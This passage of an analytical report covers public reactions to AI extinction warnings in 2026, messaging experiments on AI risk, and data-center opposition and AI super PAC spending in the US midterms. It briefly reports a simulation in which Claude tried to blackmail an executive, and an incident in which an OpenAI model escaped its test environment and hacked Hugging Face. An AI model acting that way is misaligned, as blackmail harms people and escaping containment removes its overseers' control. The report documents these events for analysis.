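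Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations with confidence. Most likely, data centers and the summer's incidents had prepared the audience, and the confirmation from inside Anthropic turned a resignation into a major story. Chance and imitation may explain why it reached 100 million views instead of 10 million.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. In its report on the Anthropic insiders, Axios described two supposed benefits of such talk, higher valuations and regulation that would favor the largest companies. The timing in September 2026 looked suspicious because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

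Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he owned none of it. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, where he owned equity, but he had criticized that company at least as harshly, which was unlikely to raise its value.

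The employees who stayed gave up nothing comparable. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were really just scared. Zeteo asked whether he would do so once Anthropic's shares went on sale. His promise is weak evidence, because making it required no sacrifice. Hubinger's statement is harder to explain as advertising, because he said publicly, weeks before a planned share sale, that his company did not know how to control the product it was trying to build.

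Coxon described executives as toning down their fears in public, which also counts against the charge that AI companies use fear to sell, since a company doing that would exaggerate its fears. The 2022 survey is further evidence against the charge because it covered machine learning researchers in general, many of whom had no shares in these companies.

Employees' warnings can benefit their employer even when they are sincere. Paddo argued that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", because it let him share the public's alarm while defending Anthropic's decision to keep building. Amodei has also asked for regulation, and large companies can usually afford to comply with rules that would burden a small competitor. The charge that these warnings are marketing is therefore more plausible as a description of how companies benefit from them than of why researchers give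 them. Newport offered another motive for continuing to build, a quasi-religious belief among some leaders and staff that superintelligence will either save or destroy the world.

Amodei's critics in the industry make nearly the opposite complaint, that his warnings have turned the public against AI. Both complaints could be true if the warnings convince investors that AI will be enormously powerful and voters that it is a threat. But if they were meant to advertise AI to the general public, they have worked very badly.

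## How messages about AI risk change people's views

Reading a warning about AI catastrophe makes people take the danger somewhat more seriously, at least for a few minutes afterward. It does not seem to make them worry less about present harms such as bias and job loss. The evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages. The groups should be alike to begin with, so a clear difference in their later answers must come from what they read, not from other news.

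### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest test, three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person was randomly assigned to read either nothing or five headlines with opening lines on one subject: existential risk, AI's present harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

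The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. This is equivalent to about one in four readers raising their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs. On a ten-point scale, which the June participants also used, the rise was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance. Even after reading about extinction, people still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe.

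If talk of extinction distracted people, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of present harms. These are the changes in those ratings, compared with people who saw no headlines:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
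| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their p-values. Without the adjustment, three or four tests would pass the threshold even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

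The only sign that these messages distract people from present harms is a 0.42-point fall in concern in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall was probably due to chance, because it did not recur a month later when a larger sample answered on the same scale. The other six estimates all show more concern about present harms, though only one increase is clearly larger than chance would produce.

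The main weakness is how little the experiments resemble ordinary news reading. Participants saw five headlines once and answered immediately. Normally, people choose their news and see big stories repeatedly for weeks.

### Longer texts and human-like language

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026, randomly assigned each one a packet of seven or eight pages to read, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Four of the packets explained either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or mechanical terms. For example, the human-like wording was that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the mechanical wording was that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

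The wording made almost no difference. Across both technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI does harm and whether it will replace experts, and was inconclusive on the other. Critics such as Luccioni and LaCroix object to language that presents AI as an agent with a will of its own. That language may be inaccurate, as they argue, but reading it in a single session did not change what readers believed. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure might.

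Another packet, which 97 people read, contained warnings: excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Hinton's departure from Google, and an account of a simulation in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive. On a five-point scale, their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their average confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The evidence that opinion changed is very strong (the answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not), but the change was less than half a point.

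Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people only with their own earlier answers, so they could not rule out that taking the survey had changed their minds. Readers of the other packets, who serve as a rough comparison group, became slightly more favorable to AI, by 0.05 to 0.13 steps. This suggests that the warnings lowered opinion of AI by about half a step compared with neutral reading.

The same check casts doubt on one of the paper's results. Among people who had just read about catastrophe, average fear of losing control of AI went from 3.21 to 3.07, which Hou and colleagues counted as inconclusive. But participants responded to different statements in the two surveys. The first survey used mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and the second used stark ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 even among readers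 of the neutral packets, so the warnings may well have increased this fear, with the change in statements hiding the increase.

### Newcomers and experts

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

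The change in the median overstates how much the evening changed people's views. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent, and the study counted each range as its midpoint, so the median jumps 20 points if the middle person's answer moves from the first of those ranges to the second. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

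The Harvard study had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title. About half of the roughly 180 attendees did not complete both surveys, and those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-authored the study. AI researchers asked nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5 percent, but the Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

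People who knew less about the subject tended to raise their estimates more. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, 60 percent raised their estimate, and the group's average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 3 points among the 32 who already knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to prove much, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result. AI experts in that survey generally liked the safety articles they read, but their concern rose so slightly that the change could have been chance.

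Warnings about AI risk seem to work best on people who are new to the argument. If so, later warnings should persuade fewer people as the subject becomes familiar, though they may still remind people of what they already believe.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023, weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, the journal Nature published an editorial whose title began "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The researcher Timnit Gebru called such warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI themselves. The House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

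*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind these complaints. According to this reasoning, talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI is doing now because it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they lobby to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

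Swoboda and colleagues examined whether each claimed effect had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates over tobacco and energy, where they played down the dangers, so their influence on AI policy may not depend on warnings of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risks, which suggests that such warnings did not distract him from more immediate harms.

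They conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check their examples.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments address only part of this dispute. They show that people can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less concerned about bias or job loss. But participants could give both dangers the highest rating, while legislatures, foundations and newspapers have limited time, money and front-page space. Giving more of these to one issue leaves less for others, whatever the public thinks. Hoes made a suitably limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was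 "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan publicly admitted that he had been wrong to fear that concern about some AI risks would distract from others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing individual opinion from the rival coalitions that lobby for safety and for ethics. He thought the fear had proved unfounded for the coalitions too, because each had often benefited from the other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

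There is less evidence about institutions than about individuals, and it is mixed. Existential risk dominated the agenda of the 2023 British summit, which is the kind of displacement critics feared. Swoboda and colleagues replied that an international summit naturally deals with global dangers. In newsrooms, existential risk could have displaced little other AI coverage before 2025, since it appeared in less than 3 percent of AI articles in the 27-country study. Swoboda and colleagues also noted that organizations working on AI ethics continued to receive grants, but those organizations might have received more without the attention to existential risk. Measuring displacement would require comparing what donors and committees had planned to do with their money and time with what they did after a major warning.

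A reader of the post that quoted Narayanan pointed out that concern about present harms might draw attention away from extinction risk even if the reverse is false. The post itself blamed AI ethics for making "safety" a toxic word in the Trump administration and so hurting people who wanted to discuss existential risk, but this is one commentator's impression.

### Which messages move people to act

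Campaigners want people who share their concerns to sign petitions, call their representatives and vote. They disagree about whether talking about extinction is the right way to persuade people to do these things.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that existential risk is the wrong message. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans from online panels. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs scored best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or next to last in most groups, though adults under 25 ranked it fourth.

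Three psychological reasons have been proposed for why people may not respond to warnings about AI risk. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of the death of the teenager Adam Raine.

Trippenbach and two of the co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and the paper is openly about how to mobilize people against AI risk, including catastrophic risk. They share the fear that they advise others not to lead with, so they had no obvious ideological reason to want this result. But they have a campaign strategy to defend, and the test cannot support all of it.

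A message that ranks last can still be effective. In a hypothetical example, 10 percent of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 40 percent would after reading about jobs, and 30 percent would after reading about extinction. The extinction message ranks last but still triples the number of signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that read nothing, and they recorded which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone signed a petition or made a call. Their focus groups also give a reason for caution about jobs, the top-ranked theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

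Personal stories have a similar limitation. *The As-If Machine* (2026) found that using AI to help people imagine what distant policy risks would mean for their own lives could make those risks feel closer. But it also cites earlier research in which stories about individual cases did little to change attitudes toward the system behind them, so a parent horrified by one chatbot may delete it without changing their view of the AI industry.

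A real incident may strengthen the extinction message more than better wording does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

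These were small discussions without random assignment, and Engagious was looking for a script that would sell safety rules. Between the two rounds it also changed other parts of the script, for instance by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. The result still makes sense. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzed the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their ideas of cause and effect, much less in their values. A chief executive's warning is another forecast, so it doesn't give people the evidence about cause and effect that an actual escape does.

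Engagious found that its July participants supported all six policies in the script, such as government testing and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for only those policies may therefore not need to convince people of the extinction risk, but a campaign to halt superintelligence probably does, because job losses alone would hardly justify a halt.

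### Belief, behavior and priority

Information about AI's harms may change people's beliefs and policy views without changing their behavior. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 people, of whom 482 received information that AI tools can erode children's quantitative skills. Their beliefs shifted by 0.43 standard deviations, a large effect for a single piece of information, and went from expecting a benefit to expecting harm. Their demand for the tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose. Parents who consider a tool harmful may still not want their own child to be the only one without it, which gives them a reason to prefer a rule that applies to everyone.

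The message was about schooling, so the result may not apply to warnings about extinction. If it does, those warnings should increase support for laws more than they drive away customers.

People who believe AI threatens humanity need not treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent named AI among their top two issues. Only about 2 percent did both, since 25 percent thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. So about 7 percent of those who thought extinction was likely named AI as a top issue (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be wider or zero, but the belief had little to do with whether voters considered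 AI a leading issue.

### The reaction of September 2026

Three months later, Coxon's resignation put an extinction warning in front of a very large audience. This challenges the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with such a message. Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, written within days of the resignation, drew the opposite lesson, that "fear is the simplest story". It argued that earlier warnings had failed to catch on, but that the Hugging Face incident and AI's advances in mathematics had since made people more receptive.

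The reaction to Coxon's warning refutes the claim that people cannot engage with extinction. It does not refute the message test, which measured something different. Trippenbach and colleagues compared unsigned sentences in October 2025, before the escapes and most of the anger at data centers. Coxon's warning came from a named person who had made a sacrifice, and colleagues confirmed it. Trippenbach and colleagues also predicted that a bold message would catch the public's attention and that most people would then dismiss it, so a large audience in the first week is consistent with their view.

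Later events are a better test and partly contradict them. The share of Americans who put AI among their priorities for the government nearly doubled between August and early October. That would not have happened if people had dismissed the warning, although the arguments over data centers may account for some of the rise. Evidence that people acted on the warning is harder to find. The reaction that reporters documented came mostly from politicians and AI researchers, who needed no mobilizing, while the mass protests of 2026 had taken place in July and were about data centers, as Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. That fits the advice to begin with what people can see from their own homes.

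Both sides could therefore be right about different audiences. Warnings about extinction got a rapid response from people who already followed AI or held office, while concrete local harms brought ordinary people out to protest. Repeating the 2025 test of 18 messages would show whether the events of September changed the ranking. Adding a control group that read none of the messages would show whether even the lowest-ranked one persuades people.

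### How long effects last, and who gives the warning

None of the experiments on extinction messages questioned people again later. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinion in the same session as the message. *The As-If Machine* also left lasting effects to future research. The half-step fall that Hou and colleagues' figures imply could have faded within a day, or it could have grown as readers noticed more stories of the same kind. Polls are a poor substitute because they cannot separate the lasting effect of an old warning from the effect of a recent one.

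Party cues are another gap in the research. On subjects such as climate change, many people adopt the positions of politicians they trust, so a warning from one side can harden opposition on the other. As of 2025, this had largely not happened with AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI science more negatively than climate science, but that their political leanings made less difference to their views of AI science.

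The dial tests suggest that the messenger already mattered by the summer of 2026, since the executives' warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Themes divided people too. In the 2025 message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. But none of these studies randomly attributed the same warning to a Democrat or a Republican, so they don't measure the effect of a party cue.

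Politicians from both parties took up Coxon's warning, which should have kept partisan cues weak. Yet in YouGov's poll less than two weeks later, Democrats were still far more likely than Republicans to consider the risks of AI very serious. Part of that gap existed before Coxon resigned. President Trump, who probably influences Republican voters more than any senator does, had also dismissed the subject only days before the poll.

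## Elections, campaign money and opposition to data centers

In the November 3, 2026 midterm elections, voters rejected data centers in nearly every place that held a vote on them. Most of the money that AI groups put into competitive general-election races went to losing candidates. But Democrats won almost everywhere, including in races where AI groups spent nothing, so it is hard to show that many politicians lost their seats because of AI.

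### Why data centers came before fear of advanced AI

Public worry about an issue threatens a politician only if it could change votes. In Wlezien's model, an issue cannot favor either candidate if both take the same position on it, however strongly voters feel. To benefit from the issue, a challenger has to take the popular side and make sure voters know that the candidates differ. An incumbent who expects this attack can also switch to the popular side first, in which case the issue changes policy without deciding an election.

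Data centers suited this kind of politics much better than fear of advanced AI did, because towns cannot vote on whether a future model will escape human control. A data center is built in a specific place, and its developer usually needs permission from a local government. Residents who object can fill a council meeting, collect signatures for a referendum or vote the council out.

Data centers also became linked to household bills. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, argued that they were the one part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against. He cited a Consumer Reports finding that one in five Americans had cut back on groceries to pay for electricity. In a late-October survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, voters' leading worry about data centers was higher electricity bills (23 percent), followed by harm from AI and strain on the power grid (15 percent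 each). OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in the result, but the ranking is plausible.

Some of the anger was about who makes the decisions. In the same survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the data centers themselves. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, as saying that rural Texans saw the same officials closing schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers".

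### From local protests to governors

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The total includes delayed projects that may still go ahead. According to Lichtenberg, three polling organizations found that national opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. Local opponents were already stopping projects during this shift, so their campaigns may have helped to change national opinion as well as benefiting from it.

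By September, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll had both found that at least 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area, which made data centers less popular than nuclear plants. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed building them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

Governors of both parties responded before anyone had voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed the industry to their states, but over the summer both moved to pause or restrict construction. President Trump, by contrast, wrote in August that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

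In 2026, companies responded to complaints about electricity bills. In January, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centers. In February, Anthropic promised to cover price increases that its data centers caused for consumers. In March, several companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power they needed.

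Households cannot easily check such promises, because bills also rise with fuel prices and repairs to old lines, and state regulators decide how a utility divides the cost of new plants among its customers. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cited, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sponsored a bill to keep consumers and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers required, but it did not pass.

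Georgia's voters elect the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, after a campaign in which data centers' effect on utility bills became a heated issue. They won a third seat in November 2026 and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996.

### The local votes of November 3

The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of the 47 local measures Lundry tracked in ten states, with 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Two days after the election, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a slightly smaller count with the same single exception.

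In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but residents still voted to overturn all four rezonings, with about 80 percent in favor of overturning them. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent of voters supported restrictions, with more than 10,000 ballots cast.

The side favoring restrictions did better when the question was directly about data centers. It averaged 81 percent of the vote on advisory questions about whether voters wanted data centers, and 79 percent on specific projects. It averaged only 51 percent on procedural rules that did not mention data centers, such as whether a township should adopt zoning. Its one defeat was on such a rule in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

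These votes are the clearest evidence of what people wanted, because voters weren't also choosing a candidate or party. However, they took place only where somebody had organized one, and 260,000 ballots is a tiny share of those cast in a national election. The votes were also about construction, and a town that bans data centers makes it harder for a developer to expand but doesn't require it to test its models more carefully.

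### Two networks of super PACs

Two rival networks of super PACs, each with one arm supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans, did most of the AI industry's spending on the midterms.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, favors light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Other large donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna. Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that the network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

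Public First formed a few months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) put Anthropic's contribution at $20 million by March, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's money went to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a large donation for a group's other work lets the group spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

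Both networks followed a model that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024 through the super PAC Fairshake. An industry raises a very large sum, spends some of it to defeat a few critics and uses the rest to support likely winners in both parties. Other lawmakers then hesitate to support regulation because they fear becoming targets, so the method can work even in races where the group spends nothing.

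Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One AI political network, Leading the Future, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and another, Public First, spent about $15 million to support him. Estimates of total spending range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Fortune, 2026).

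Bores lost in June, but Leading the Future gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." OpenAI was connected to the race through its president and investors. Other candidates could conclude that a supporter of AI regulation could win an expensive race if the companies were fighting over a different candidate.

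### Advertisements that left out AI

Much of the advertising bought with this money avoided the subject of AI. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $747,000 on the Texas congressional candidate Chris Gober, nearly half of all advertising for him in the primary, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. One of the network's Texas ads promoted a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI. In the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto groups ran television ads and sent fliers that only occasionally mentioned either technology, according to Fortune (2026).

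It made sense for the ads not to mention AI, since most voters in both parties wanted more regulation. But because the ads left AI out, a victory for one of these candidates doesn't show whether voters support it. One ad in Kansas, from the conservative AI group Alliance for a Better Future, did promote AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers. By comparison, AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races over the whole election cycle. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Husted "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline".

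As opposition grew, the AI networks largely withdrew from close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign-finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked the data centers and AI systems "that no one asked for".

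### How the AI money did

Reports that AI money suffered a huge defeat usually count crypto money as well. Together, the two industries' super PACs spent about $250 million. Crypto groups spent $170 million of that, according to the writer Molly White's final tally in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which leaves roughly $79 million for AI.

The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side these groups supported had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Separating her figures by industry gives a different picture. Some of the sums include spending in the primaries:

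| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Result for their side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | none listed | over $64 million | Lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million | none listed | Lost |
| Wisconsin, 1st District | none listed | $1.9 million | Lost |
| Texas Senate | none listed | $1.4 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million | $810,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 | $200,000 | Lost |
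| Maine Senate | $810,000 | none listed | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 | $700,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 | none listed | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $1.1 million, split between the two sides | none listed | Mixed |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 | $13.9 million | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $1.6 million | none listed | Won |

In the nine defeats, AI groups had spent about $7 million and crypto groups about $69 million, nearly all of it in Ohio. AI groups spent nothing in three of the nine races. In the other six, the AI money came from groups with different aims: Leading the Future in South Carolina, Public First in Alabama, and Alliance for a Better Future in the remaining four. Supporters of AI regulation won the Colorado race, where they had opposed the Republican incumbent.

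The AI industry spent more in South Carolina than in any other competitive general-election race. Stan estimated that it spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, somewhat more than White's estimate. Graham's loss was embarrassing for the industry, particularly because Andrews had made data centers part of her campaign, but one race is not enough to establish a pattern.

The super PACs describe their records more favorably. During the primaries, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed the winner in every race it entered except the one in Manhattan. In November, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won. The group called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although in the closest races most Republicans backed by either camp lost.

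Such win rates mean little without knowing which candidates were likely to win anyway. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She concluded that AI groups had also raised their win rates by backing likely winners. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

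Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Its money may also have bought goodwill among the safe incumbents it supported, which would not show up in election results.

### Whether voters punished the AI industry

Several news outlets read the election as a revolt against AI. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) described voters as fighting back against "tech oligarchs". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) made the milder, more defensible claim that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win.

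The most specific evidence came from Newsweek, which had rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day, 13 were boosters. But Republicans were much friendlier to data centers than Democrats, averaging 3.64 on Newsweek's five-point scale compared with 1.97. So in a year when Republicans lose, many of the defeated members will be boosters whether or not voters care about AI.

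Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of the Republicans in vulnerable seats were boosters. If AI had no influence on who lost, the chance of finding at least 13 boosters among 15 losers would be

105 × 0.8¹³ × 0.2² + 15 × 0.8¹⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.40

or 40 percent. Newsweek needed to compare the losers with Republicans who held on in similar districts, and it did not.

The national swing was large enough to explain most of the defeats. *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo from The Bench, a group that recruits Democratic candidates, counted 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in seats that Trump had carried by at least ten points. The group's Senate candidate in Kansas did 21 points better than the 2024 result, and AI groups had spent $81,000 there, far too little to have caused that swing. In Texas, where White listed no AI super PAC money in the Senate race, the Democrat James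 Talarico improved on the 2024 result by 25.5 points. These swings are probably larger than average, because The Bench chose which candidates to highlight. Talarico had campaigned to end a tax break for data centers, so the Texas result is better evidence about AI money than about data centers.

Other wealthy donors fared no better. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's choice lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration.

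Surveys of voters gave very different answers about how much data centers mattered, mostly because they asked different questions:

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | about 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centers had "a lot" or "some" influence | 57% |
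| TrueDot.ai, asked first whether there was any influence | The positions had influenced their vote | 33% |
| TrueDot.ai | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centers were the country's most important issue | 3% |

TrueDot.ai randomly assigned each of its 1,952 respondents to one of the two questions about influence, so the 24-point gap comes from the wording. People asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered at least a little, but many say it did not matter when given that option. The NBC exit poll probably overstated the influence of data centers for the same reason. Even in that poll, government corruption (90 percent) and the cost of living (89 percent) ranked far above data centers.

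Party loyalty also limited the effect of this opposition on votes. In the CBS exit poll, 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that these voters overwhelmingly chose Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but so did most voters with almost any other complaint about the government.

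Data centers may still have helped Democrats at the margin. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) described a survey in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points. Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, wants politicians to believe this. Even so, the lead is much larger than the two points by which Americans trusted Democrats more on AI in September. Democrats seem to have turned local complaints about data centers into an advantage they lacked on AI as a whole.

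Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), however, cited an analysis in which Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Candidates in harder races may have been more likely to run these ads, which would make the ads look less effective than they were. Reason attributed the result to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left Democrats with less of a difference to advertise. If so, the issue affected candidates' promises even in races it did not decide.

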